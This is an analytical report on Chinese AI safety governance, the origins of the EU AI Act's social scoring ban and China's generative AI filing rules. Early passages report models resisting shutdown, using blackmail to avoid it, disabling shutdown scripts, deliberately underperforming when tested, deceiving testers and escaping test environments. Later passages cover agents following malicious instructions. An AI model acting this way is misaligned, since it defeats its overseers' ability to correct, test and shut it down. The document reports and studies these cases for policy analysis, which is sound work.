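Two months later, CAICT described loss of control in more concrete terms, using evidence from American tests of American models. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in seven of 100 runs, and tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid shutdown in 84% of cases.

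### Three versions of one framework

Under the CAC's guidance, TC260 has released a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, so readers can follow how its treatment of loss of control has changed. For the latest version, TC260 also brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC technical centre, as well as research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

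TC260 released the first version of the framework on 9 September 2024 (SESEC, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, 2024). Loss of control comes last in its list of risks, under ethics. TC260 presented it as a future danger, warning that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

Version 2.0 of TC260's framework, released in September 2025, added preventing loss of control to its general principles and introduced a system for grading risks. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They also thought the framework could preview future standards and perhaps regulations.

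TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out on 14 September 2026. In the preface, the committee says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will exceed their control. Among the flaws of models themselves, the committee now lists, alongside hallucination, gaining access to systems without permission, deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing instructions.

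A separate box gives examples without naming companies. Some models have disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, some have detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, and others have broken out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. In two years, TC260 went from describing a possible future to reporting behaviour that testers had already seen. The framework also has a long new appendix on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

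The same TC260 document also calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) of AI governance and lists other countries' export controls as a supply-chain risk. A reader could accurately quote the preface to show that China fears runaway AI, or the line about innovation to show that it wants to develop AI faster.

None of the three versions is law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, called the framework a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to, in a broadcast interview reprinted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* sees the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules. (China's binding rules are a separate matter and concentrate more on political content.)

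The change since CAICT's ranking may reflect the events of 2026, but the two institutions also answer to different parts of the government, CAICT to the industry ministry and TC260's project to the CAC.

### The case for open-weight models

China's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is probably where its policy differs most from what many Western safety researchers want. A developer can't recall such a model once people have downloaded it. Xi nevertheless told the audience at WAIC in July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China reports.

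Supporters present open models as public goods for countries that can't build their own, but they also have commercial and diplomatic reasons for supporting them. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* notes that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. It describes access to models as the main benefit that China can offer through WAICO.

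TC260 also makes part of the safety argument for openness. In version 3.0, it lists weaknesses of both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model designs the safeguards alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them. With an open model, people can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. TC260 doesn't say which weakness is worse, but in an emergency the open model's is, because a company can switch off a closed model.

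Beijing seems to judge the balance model by model. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* infers that officials didn't regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Lab heads told Graylin at WAIC that nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing weights. But that same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the most capable models. China had adopted new AI export controls by late October, but AI Safety in China wrote that these did not mean the end of open weights.

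### What companies and laboratories do

Chinese companies have made safety commitments of their own. CAICT drew up the commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024, and 22 companies had signed by the time of CAICT's January 2026 report. In July 2025, 18 companies published accounts of what they were doing under six headings, which ranged from data security to research on frontier risks. By comparison, CAICT counts 20 signatories worldwide to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul.

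A frontier safety framework describes how a company will test its AI models and what it will do as they become more capable. At least 12 companies worldwide had one in 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report*. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a forum post from late 2025, says that none of the leading Chinese companies had published one, although Zhipu AI had promised in Seoul to explain how it would handle severe risks. The post also found no documented safety testing of DeepSeek's V3.2 model before its release. It proposes that Beijing require these frameworks, arguing that they would serve goals the party already professes and that regulators have the tools to enforce them.

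Chinese AI companies showed signs of change in 2026. In September and October, *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department, that GLM-5.3 had come out in stages, and that Moonshot was making Kimi less useful for cyberattacks. These steps are modest, but the staged release and the changes to Kimi each put some limit on a product.

People who spoke to Chinese laboratories at WAIC were less encouraged. Graylin found that the companies generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, which they already consider burdensome, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Several companies argued that American chip controls make the problem worse by leaving them less computing power for testing. This is probably partly true, but companies that want more chips have an interest in saying so, and they would not necessarily use extra chips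 for safety.

In CAICT's independent tests of 15 Chinese coding models, people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases, the code could cause real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to trick them. CAICT rated most of the models as medium risk, which suggests that it wasn't trying to flatter the industry.

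In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested recent models for more extreme dangers in seven areas, including biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. For each area it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which development or use should stop. Some models crossed a yellow line, but none crossed a red one. The red lines are advisory because the laboratory can't force a company to stop.

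Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the broadest continuing comparison of risks from Chinese and foreign models. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform tests how capable each model is and how well its safeguards work, then combines the results into a Risk Index, so a model that becomes more capable without better safeguards scores as riskier.

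In late 2025, Concordia AI reported in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* that the highest risk index any model had reached rose over a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier at first and then improved in some areas.

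The 2026 updates are more worrying. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. According to AI Safety in China, it reported in August that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in the method could explain some of the rise.

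The gap between Chinese and American safeguards hasn't closed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), was only a few months behind the leading American models in capability but far behind in safety. People who fear a race can therefore point to Chinese companies releasing very capable models with weaker safeguards. It is less clear whether competition with America is the reason, because competition among Chinese companies and the low priority of safety within them would have the same effect.

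### Are the warnings meant for foreigners?

Some Western readers suspect that Chinese talk of extreme risks is insincere and meant to make China look responsible or persuade Americans to slow down. Remler makes a related argument that Beijing leaves "AI safety" undefined when it speaks to foreigners, which hides the authoritarian meaning the term has at home.

Many of the warnings are in Chinese and for people in China, so they are unlikely to be an attempt to fool foreigners. Logogram points out that most of the statements it collected from Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo appeared on Chinese platforms. Many came from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. The party's 2024 call for AI safety oversight was part of a domestic policy plan, Xi addressed his April 2025 remarks to the Politburo, and Zhou Hui's proposal appeared in a Chinese academic journal.

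Some of the evidence is harder to interpret because it was also meant for foreign audiences. TC260 plainly wanted foreign readers too, since it published version 3.0 with the Chinese and English texts in one file. Xi's speech at WAIC also had a foreign audience. Paul Triolo, who was there, heard a leading AI safety researcher joke that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". That reaction is as consistent with diplomacy as with real concern about risk.

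The World Internet Conference of November 2025 is a better test, because Beijing uses it to present itself to foreigners. If officials mainly used AI safety to impress visitors, they would surely have mentioned it there. Yet AI Safety in China reports that the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't address its safety. Zeng Yi and Ó hÉigeartaigh did release their report at the conference, which warned of threats to human survival. The omission from the official accounts counts against the idea that officials were trying to impress visitors, but it also suggests that the experts cared more about AI safety than the politicians did.

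A statement in Chinese can still be insincere. Scientists may want funding or recognition as far-sighted thinkers, a motive that Logogram considers plausible for some of them, and they may avoid contradicting the party. Paying for tests that could embarrass Chinese companies is better evidence of concern, and both CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have done so. The companies themselves had shown much less evidence of concern before 2026. Chinese experts' concern is most likely real, but it has had only a limited effect on the people who build the models.

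### The CNAS case against Chinese AI

Remler's report, published in June 2026, argues that Chinese AI threatens American security whatever Chinese scientists believe. He assesses seven leading developers, though the summary lists Baidu where the main text lists ByteDance. He divides the threats into military and cyber capabilities, control of information, and economic power. Each can reach the United States if the party-state uses AI directly or if Chinese models spread abroad until other countries depend on them.

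He also criticises the race framing, but from the opposite side to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. He argues that asking who is ahead makes Americans complacent when their lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks, and he would rather ask what Chinese models can already do. He complains that Western safety researchers and regulators have studied American systems almost exclusively and given Chinese developers a "free pass". He wants more scrutiny of China rather than more Chinese voices, but he has noticed the same gap as the people who say that Chinese work is missing from the discussion.

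Several of Remler's points hold even if Beijing's concern about risk is sincere. DeepSeek's R1 model refused harmful requests about cyberattacks less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5, and agents based on DeepSeek models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. CAICT found similar weaknesses, and TC260 accepts that people can strip the safeguards from open models. Remler is also right that when attackers run a Chinese model on their own computers, American defenders can't cut it off, though the same is true of American open-weight models. R1 was an old model by mid-2026, and Concordia AI's finding that safeguards against misuse have improved suggests that the exact figures are out of date.

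His legal and military points are also valid. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and even a company with an excellent safety team would have to obey it. Beihang University, which works closely with the Chinese military, has filed patents that use DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms. Someone can worry about losing control of AI and still want to use it in weapons, as many American officials do.

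Remler is right that China's AI governance is an instrument of political control, but it is also about safety, and he is less convincing when he writes that it "is not about safety in the Western sense". He cites the concern with the "existing social order" in version 2.0 of TC260's framework, but the same version made preventing loss of control a general principle. Version 3.0, published after his report, has passages on models that resist shutdown or deceive testers that could appear almost unchanged in a Western safety report.

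Remler dismisses cooperation, calling people who favour working with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of how the party uses AI safety. The two governments would have little to discuss if Chinese concern about losing control of AI were fake. But if Chinese experts do fear it, the governments could exchange information about the risk while the United States keeps Chinese models out of sensitive systems. Remler largely sets uncontrolled AI aside because he accepts that the risk may not be unique to China.

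His most practical proposal is for the US Department of Commerce to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. This would not require any judgement about sincerity. When he wrote, the department had published three assessments, after delays of weeks or months.

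## How did a mistaken picture of China's social credit system influence the EU AI Act?

A mistaken picture of China's social credit system probably shaped the first draft of the EU AI Act's ban on "social scoring", though it had less influence on the final text. The ban, part of the 2024 Act, broadly covers using AI to rate people on their behaviour or character and then treating some of them unfairly because of the rating. European officials and journalists often explained the ban by pointing to China's system, but many of them described one that doesn't exist, in which the state uses AI to give every citizen a single score.

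### What the social credit system is

In the popular account, Chinese authorities watch what everyone does, add or subtract points, and use the total to decide who may travel, borrow money or get a good education. Verdict, a technology news site, said in its coverage of the EU's plans that people in China could face restrictions on movement for offences such as eating on public transport or playing loud music.

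The real system is a loose collection of programmes, most of which deal with companies. Government agencies share records of which firms have broken regulations, so that several agencies can act against the same offender. Banks can use these records to judge small businesses that have little credit history. Some local governments also run voluntary scoring schemes for residents. A good score might bring cheaper bus fares or let someone borrow library books without a deposit. The national government has never introduced a score for every citizen.

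The most controversial programme for individuals is a court blacklist. Chinese courts list people who evade a judgment in bad faith, including the legal representatives of companies that do so. People on the list can't travel by air or high-speed train, stay in four- or five-star hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. These penalties are harsh, and some affect the whole family, but they follow from a court judgment, not a score. Popular stories that Beijing universities rejected students because their parents were blacklisted are untrue.

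AI also plays a much smaller part in the system than most outsiders assume. In *China's digital paradox*, an article for MERICS, a German research institute on China, Brussee describes the system as fragmented and almost entirely dependent on people and simple digital tools. The programme's model cities claimed to have collected billions of pieces of data, but most of it was low quality or irrelevant. Brussee also asks why Beijing would want a single score, since officials would learn very little from a number that mixed unpaid debts with traffic offences and everything else.

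The popular picture does have some basis in local schemes. *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, by the Brussels legal scholar Nathan Genicot, describes a project in the city of Changsha in which residents would gain points for giving blood or volunteering with the Communist Youth League, and lose points for traffic violations or failing to pay their employees. This is a government scoring people's virtue, though only in one city. But Genicot also describes China's 2014 national plan as a project to rate every citizen, which is an exaggeration. He acknowledges that the reality is "more nuanced", so even someone who knows the picture's weaknesses can repeat it.

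### From the 2021 draft to the final law

The ban originated in ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission, the EU's executive, in 2019. The group accepted that organisations already scored people for particular purposes, but it was more worried about what it called "normative citizen scoring", a general assessment of someone's moral personality that would affect all areas of life. Genicot thinks the experts clearly had China's project in mind.

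The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft ban, which ETSI's *Comments on the European Proposal for the AI Regulation* quotes, covered scoring by public authorities "or on their behalf" and referred to the "trustworthiness" of the people they scored. The EU dropped both phrases before adopting the law in 2024, and the ban is now Article 5(1)(c).

| | 2021 draft | Adopted Article 5(1)(c) |
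|---|---|---|
| Who may not do it | Public authorities, or others acting for them | Anyone, including companies |
| What the AI system assesses | The trustworthiness of individuals | Individuals or groups, with no mention of trustworthiness |
| What the assessment uses | Social behaviour, or known or predicted characteristics | The same, plus characteristics inferred from other data |

The adopted ban applies only if the score leads to at least one of two kinds of worse treatment. The first occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, as when a welfare office penalises someone for their behaviour on social media. The second is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

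The main pressure to extend the social scoring ban to companies came from within Europe. In June 2021, the EU's data protection bodies (EDPB and EDPS, 2021) argued that social media and cloud companies could also conduct social scoring, and asked for a ban on "any type" of it. The Council, which represents the member states, accepted the extension in late 2022, and the European Parliament followed in 2023. Genicot describes it as the only major amendment to the social scoring ban, which lawmakers debated much less than facial recognition.

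The European Commission published its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are non-binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law. One of their examples is a municipality that uses AI to score its residents' trustworthiness. It blacklists people with low scores, withdraws their public benefits and watches them more closely. Offences include volunteering too little, returning library books late and putting rubbish out on the wrong day.

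This looks like a composite of the Chinese system as Europeans imagined it. It combines the volunteering points of a local scheme with a blacklist, which in China is mainly a tool of the courts, and brings back the word "trustworthiness", which lawmakers had removed from the article. In another example, even closer to the popular picture, a government rates its citizens on their social lives, online activity, shopping and bill payments, and people with low scores struggle to travel, rent a flat or find a job.

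The ban would hardly affect China's actual system, even if it applied there. It covers only AI, and the guidelines generally exclude the scoring of companies, so most of the corporate records and probably the court blacklist would fall outside it. It could cover a local scheme if the city used AI to calculate the scores. Germany and Italy had China in mind when they proposed the wording against social scoring in a UN pledge, but China readily joined the pledge, presumably because it didn't recognise its own system in the description.

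### How good is the evidence that China inspired the ban?

The word "China" does not appear in the AI Act, so the case that ideas about China's social credit system influenced it depends on what people said about the law and on the law's wording.

The strongest evidence is a statement by Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, who had worked on the Act from the beginning. In *Artificial intelligence*, Breton (2023) gave social scoring as an example of a risky use of AI, saying that "China uses it to control individuals" and that the Commission was proposing to ban such applications in Europe. This comes close to an official admission, and Genicot relies on it when he calls the ban "explicitly inspired by China". But Breton was speaking two years after the Commission published its draft. The statement was based on a newspaper interview in which he was promoting the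 law, and he may have chosen China because readers would recognise the example.

Other EU bodies made the same connection. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body, called for an "all-out ban" in September 2021 and cited Chinese practice as a warning. A study for the European Parliament mentioned China's "social credit score system" in a discussion of mass surveillance. These documents show the idea was common in Brussels, but neither body wrote the Commission's draft.

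The wording of the 2021 draft also suggests that the mistaken picture influenced it. A ban on public authorities scoring "trustworthiness" closely matches the picture of a Chinese state that grades its citizens' morals. It fits European credit bureaus much less well, since they are often private companies and estimate whether someone will repay a loan. But a drafter who had never thought about China could have chosen the same words to describe an authoritarian government in general.

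Press coverage is the weakest evidence because it mostly shows how journalists understood the ban. Science|Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don’t comply*, an article on a leaked version of the proposal, reported concern about government scoring systems "such as those under development in China". But Business Recorder's *EU wants to ban use of AI for surveillance* linked the same plans to criticism of companies that misused scoring in hiring and lending. The part of the leaked text that Verdict quoted also didn't mention public authorities. The Commission may therefore also have had European companies in mind before it published the narrower draft.

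The data protection bodies' request is a more likely reason for the later extension to companies than lawmakers discovering their mistake about China. Breton was still describing Chinese social scoring as a fact in June 2023, after both the Council and the Parliament had agreed to cover companies, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines still contain the imagined municipality.

The evidence makes it very likely that China was one reason for the ban and an important part of how the Commission presented it. It doesn't show that the EU would have had no ban otherwise. The best way to find out would be to read internal drafting papers from 2020 and 2021.

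### What the mistake may have cost

Critics say the ban's scope is unclear. Removing "trustworthiness" took out the only word that limited the ban to judgements of character. "Social behaviour" can mean almost anything people do around others, and Genicot finds it hard to imagine an AI-based score of an individual that would not meet the definition. The ban's reach then depends on whether the data comes from an unrelated setting and whether the treatment is disproportionate.

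Both tests leave a lot of room for argument. Some lenders consider what time of day a person applied for a loan, or whom they know on social networks. Such data may help predict repayment, so a lender could call it related to credit, while the applicant could reasonably call it irrelevant. The Commission's answer is to judge each case separately. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that authorities had not announced any enforcement of the ban by the time of its analysis, so companies had no decisions to learn from.

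The picture of China explains only part of this vagueness. ETSI, a European standards body, had already asked what "unjustified or disproportionate" meant in its comments on the 2021 draft, and any law that covers both welfare offices and insurers would need some general terms. But one phrase in the final text seems to come from the imagined Chinese system. The ban requires treatment to be proportionate to the "gravity" of a person's behaviour, as if the purpose of a score were to punish misdeeds. Genicot points out that this fits a system of penalty points but not most AI scoring, which uses statistical signs to predict what someone will do next. Applying for a loan at midnight could be one such sign, for example, but it makes little sense to ask how grave it is.

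A second complaint is that blaming China drew attention away from scoring in Europe, which has a long history. In 1970 the French health ministry designed a system called GAMIN to identify children at risk of disability, using data that included their parents' occupations. It was more likely to flag children from poor families, and criticism of the system helped bring about a 1978 French law against decisions based only on automated processing. A similar rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can be traced back to that law.

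More recently, the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued families for childcare benefit fraud, using risk profiles that took account of factors such as low income and dual nationality. Many families fell heavily into debt. In Germany, a woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit bureau SCHUFA to explain her score. It told her the score, 85.96%, but gave only general information about how it was calculated. The EU's highest court ruled in December 2023 that such a score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

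The complaint about neglect is a fair criticism of the early debate, because a politician who describes social scoring as something China does gives Europeans little reason to look at their own tax offices. It is weaker as a criticism of the law itself, because the AI Act regulates many forms of scoring, such as credit scoring, without banning them, and the Commission's guidelines use cases modelled on the Dutch scandal and on a Polish system for profiling unemployed people.

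European lawmakers also missed a chance to learn from China, because those who thought of its system only as a nightmare had no reason to study how China was limiting it. Since 2021 a Chinese government centre has published two lists and updated them every year, one of the data that may go into public credit assessments and one of the rewards and penalties that may follow. Similar lists could make the EU's "unrelated" test more predictable, although they would also make scoring less flexible.

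### Can the ban stand without the myth?

*The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, an article on the draft law from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, accepts that Westerners often misunderstand the Chinese system but still defends a ban on social scoring. It argues that a government that scored people's general virtue could easily slip political offences into the criteria, for instance by deducting points for "fake news". The government would also have an excuse to monitor more and more of private life. Even a well-run scheme would be patronising, because the state would be telling people whether they were good or bad citizens.

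This argument is persuasive, and neither it nor the law's official justification depends on any fact about China. The EU AI Act's *Recital 31*, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, refers to dignity, equality and the exclusion of certain groups. It is more doubtful whether the same reasoning extends to companies. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's article suggests that people should be free to use a rating app if they have a real choice, whereas the European consumer organisation BEUC called a ban on social scoring by businesses essential for fundamental rights.

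Some opponents of extending the ban to private companies supported their case by pointing out that the popular picture of China was wrong. In *Extending AI Act's Ban on Social Scoring to the Private Sector*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Grady (2023) called the Chinese system a "myth" and argued that banning private scoring would hurt consumers. Grady is right to reject the popular picture of China, but that doesn't show whether European companies score people fairly.

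Genicot makes the best case for the final version. The GDPR allows automated decisions in some circumstances, including when the person has consented, but the ban on social scoring has no exceptions. It could protect someone whose credit score reached a landlord or an employer, as happens in the United States and Canada. In Genicot's view, a score becomes "social" through the way people use it, whatever its designer intended. If courts accepted this broad reading, a ban that began partly as a response to China would mainly protect Europeans from European organisations.

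Brussee's main objection to the myth of a universal score is that it hides real and more invasive programmes, such as Sharp Eyes, which aims to cover key public spaces in Chinese cities with video cameras. Such programmes are also easier to build than a social credit system, which needs many departments and regions to share data that officials often have reasons to withhold. A camera network has a narrower purpose and strong political backing. The Science|Business article mentions the Chinese government's use of AI to identify protesters in Hong Kong and to profile and control Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Europeans who want to avoid copying China's abuses would do better to start with these practices than with a universal score.

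## What do China's AI rules contain that English-language accounts often leave out?

China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Politicians and journalists often call the Act the world's first comprehensive AI law, which is accurate but can be mistaken for a claim that Europe regulated AI first.

### Two ways of being first

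At the end of 2021, the CAC issued its rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news feeds and online shops. In late 2022 it added rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar media. In July 2023 the CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on generative AI, which cover public chatbots. DigiChina notes that the government drafted these measures, revised them significantly and brought them into force by 15 August, less than nine months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The AI Act's first bans took effect almost a year and a half later.

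The Chinese rules are best known for controlling political content, but Qiao-Franco and van Beek write that they also address discrimination and the exploitation of delivery drivers, online shoppers and people with gambling addictions. The rules are often based on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and they allow the authorities to fine companies that don't comply.

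The EU's claim to be first depends on the word "comprehensive". The AI Act is a single law, passed by a legislature, that applies to AI across the economy. The Chinese rules are departmental regulations, which ministries and agencies can issue without a legislative vote, and each covers one kind of service. Caixin wrote in November 2026 that China still had no dedicated national AI law. China seems to have been first with binding national rules on generative AI, and the EU was first with a general law. The French law of 1978 is decades older than either, if rules on automated decisions count.

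### From finished model to public launch

A company in China that wants to offer its own model to the public as a chatbot must complete the CAC's filing procedure if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". The phrase is vague, but a general chatbot that anyone can use would almost certainly qualify.

The company applies through its provincial cyberspace office and must also file the underlying algorithm with the central CAC. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, calls this "dual filing". A company that connects an app to someone else's filed model only has to register the app with the local office (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, 2026).

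The 2023 measures set out the company's duties in general terms, and technical documents supply the detail. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* matches an early draft of the technical requirements to the measures they support. The current version is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not formally binding. But its drafters wrote it to support filing, and a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get its chatbot approved.

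CSET's English translation of the final standard is dated 28 May 2026, almost seven months after the standard took effect. The translation shows how the company would prepare.

The company first samples every source of training data, such as a website or a dataset, both before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company can't use that source. It then filters the data from the remaining sources. It also needs records of where the data came from, contracts for anything it bought, and consent for personal information. The company must combine foreign data with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, which the standard doesn't define. "Foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

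People who label training examples must pass an assessment and may not review their own work. A reviewer must approve every label used for safety training.

Next, the company writes its own test material. It needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, in every language and medium that the chatbot supports. It also needs at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should answer. The standard then recommends these tests:

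| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
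| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

A company can't pass the last test by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question, because more than 15 refusals in a sample of 300 is a failure. The questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups and history, among other subjects. The China Media Project's account of the standard describes the bank of 2,000 questions but doesn't mention this limit on refusals.

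The 31 risks also cover more than politics. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including terrorism and pornography as well as subversion. Nine are forms of discrimination, such as by sex, age or health. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and physical or mental health. The last two, serious inaccuracy and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical information.

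The company can test itself, and outside evaluators and officials can use the same methods to check the results. The CAC's public notices then list the services that passed but not how many applicants failed, so outsiders can't tell how hard it is to pass. The percentages are also hard to compare between companies, because each company writes its own questions and some will be easier than others.

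### What happens after launch

Once the chatbot is live, the company must prominently display the model's name and filing number. Under the standard, it also updates its keywords every week and its test questions every month, employs people to monitor the service, and retests the model after any important update. Users must be able to stop the company from training on what they type, and the option should be no more than four clicks away.

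The standard also requires the company to monitor users' input for illegal or unhealthy content and to announce that it will suspend people who enter such content repeatedly. A model that runs on a phone must keep safety logs that it can upload or export. In other countries, one attraction of such models is that conversations can stay on the phone.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps had completed the simpler registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the total at the end of 2025 as 748 filed services, 446 of them added that year. Another 497 services therefore completed filing in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Beijing accounted for 209 of the 748 services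 filed by the end of 2025, according to a report from the financial newswire 智通財經 (2025).

These figures make it hard to argue that filing has stopped Chinese companies from launching AI services, but they don't show whether it has made those services safer.

### Labels, ethics committees and virtual partners

China's 2022 rules on deep synthesis required providers to label synthetic media. Separate measures, in force since September 2025, require AI-generated content to carry a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata, so that other services can recognise the content. A cropped screenshot could remove both, so labels offer limited protection against anyone determined to deceive.

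China requires ethics review much earlier, before a research project begins. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued final measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees to review their projects. Certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts. An organisation can hire an outside service centre to do the reviewing. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes two changes from the draft. The government removed a phrase that would have required committees only "where conditions permit", and it barred service centres from carrying out both reviews of the same project.

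In July 2026, ETO listed a new translation of what seems to be the draft of these rules, three months after the final version had replaced it.

The reviews' effectiveness will depend on details that were still missing in April. CAICT and another state-affiliated institute planned to write standards for assessing risks and training reviewers. CAICT also said it would explore opening its own service centre, so it could end up reviewing projects under standards it had helped write.

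The newest of these rules cover AI companions, chatbots that simulate a human personality and build an emotional relationship with the user. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version in April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. Providers may no longer offer minors virtual partners, virtual family members or similar intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use a companion service, and providers must offer different modes for different age groups.

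For adults, the final rules are looser than the draft of December 2025. They apply only to "continuous emotional interaction" and exempt everyday tools such as tutoring bots. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation in an emergency, such as a user talking about suicide. Under the final version, the provider must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. According to AI Safety in China, the earlier duty would have been hard to carry out at scale. That may be true, but a company can now satisfy the rule with an automated message and a phone number, which would help the user less than a person would.

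### The general law that keeps getting delayed

The State Council first announced plans for an AI law in 2023 and repeated them in 2024, but no bill followed. Qiao-Franco and van Beek attribute the delay to more pressing economic problems. In its 2026 plan, the government again promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI. The legislature was more cautious in its plan, published the same day in May, which called for research and drafting, with a review "as circumstances permit".

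Officials have sounded more eager since then. The technology site IT之家 (2026) reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised in July to speed up the AI Law. Caixin reported a similar commitment in November to "basic, comprehensive" legislation. Neither announcement is a draft law, and companies can't yet tell which existing rules a general law would replace.

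Some Chinese lawyers see no hurry to pass a general AI law. In the Legal Daily interview *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (roughly, "Putting innovation and development first", 2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences defends the present approach, which Zhi calls "small, fast and flexible" legislation. The government regulates urgent problems separately and learns from court cases and local experiments before writing a general law. Zhi argues that AI's uses differ so much that a single law might contain little more than vague principles.

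*AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Liaowang, presents the local AI legislation already under way as a trial run for national safety rules.

Zhou Hui, who works at the same academy as Zhi, thinks the separate rules have left China with a fragmented system. Zhou complains of weak implementation, poor coordination and unclear authority, according to AI Safety in China. Their views overlap, though, because Zhi also wants to move filing and safety assessment from departmental regulations into higher-ranking law. This would make the requirements more authoritative and easier to enforce.

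Scholars have drafted several versions of a general AI law. Earlier proposals from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law run to about 30 pages each. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University published a 13-page draft. It would set out broad principles and leave the details to other laws and regulations, so it would allow what Zhi warns against. It would also give rights to people affected by AI and limit the government's use of it, two subjects that rarely come up when foreigners discuss Chinese AI law. However, its ban on mass surveillance covers only "unlawful" surveillance, so the state could still authorise its own.

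That same month, two articles in state media argued against passing a general law soon because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

### What other regulators could learn

China's companion chatbot rules went from draft to enforcement in about seven months, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. Narrow rules are quicker to write, and officials can correct a mistake in one without reopening the others. A country worried about children's use of companion chatbots could regulate them before settling on a definition of AI.

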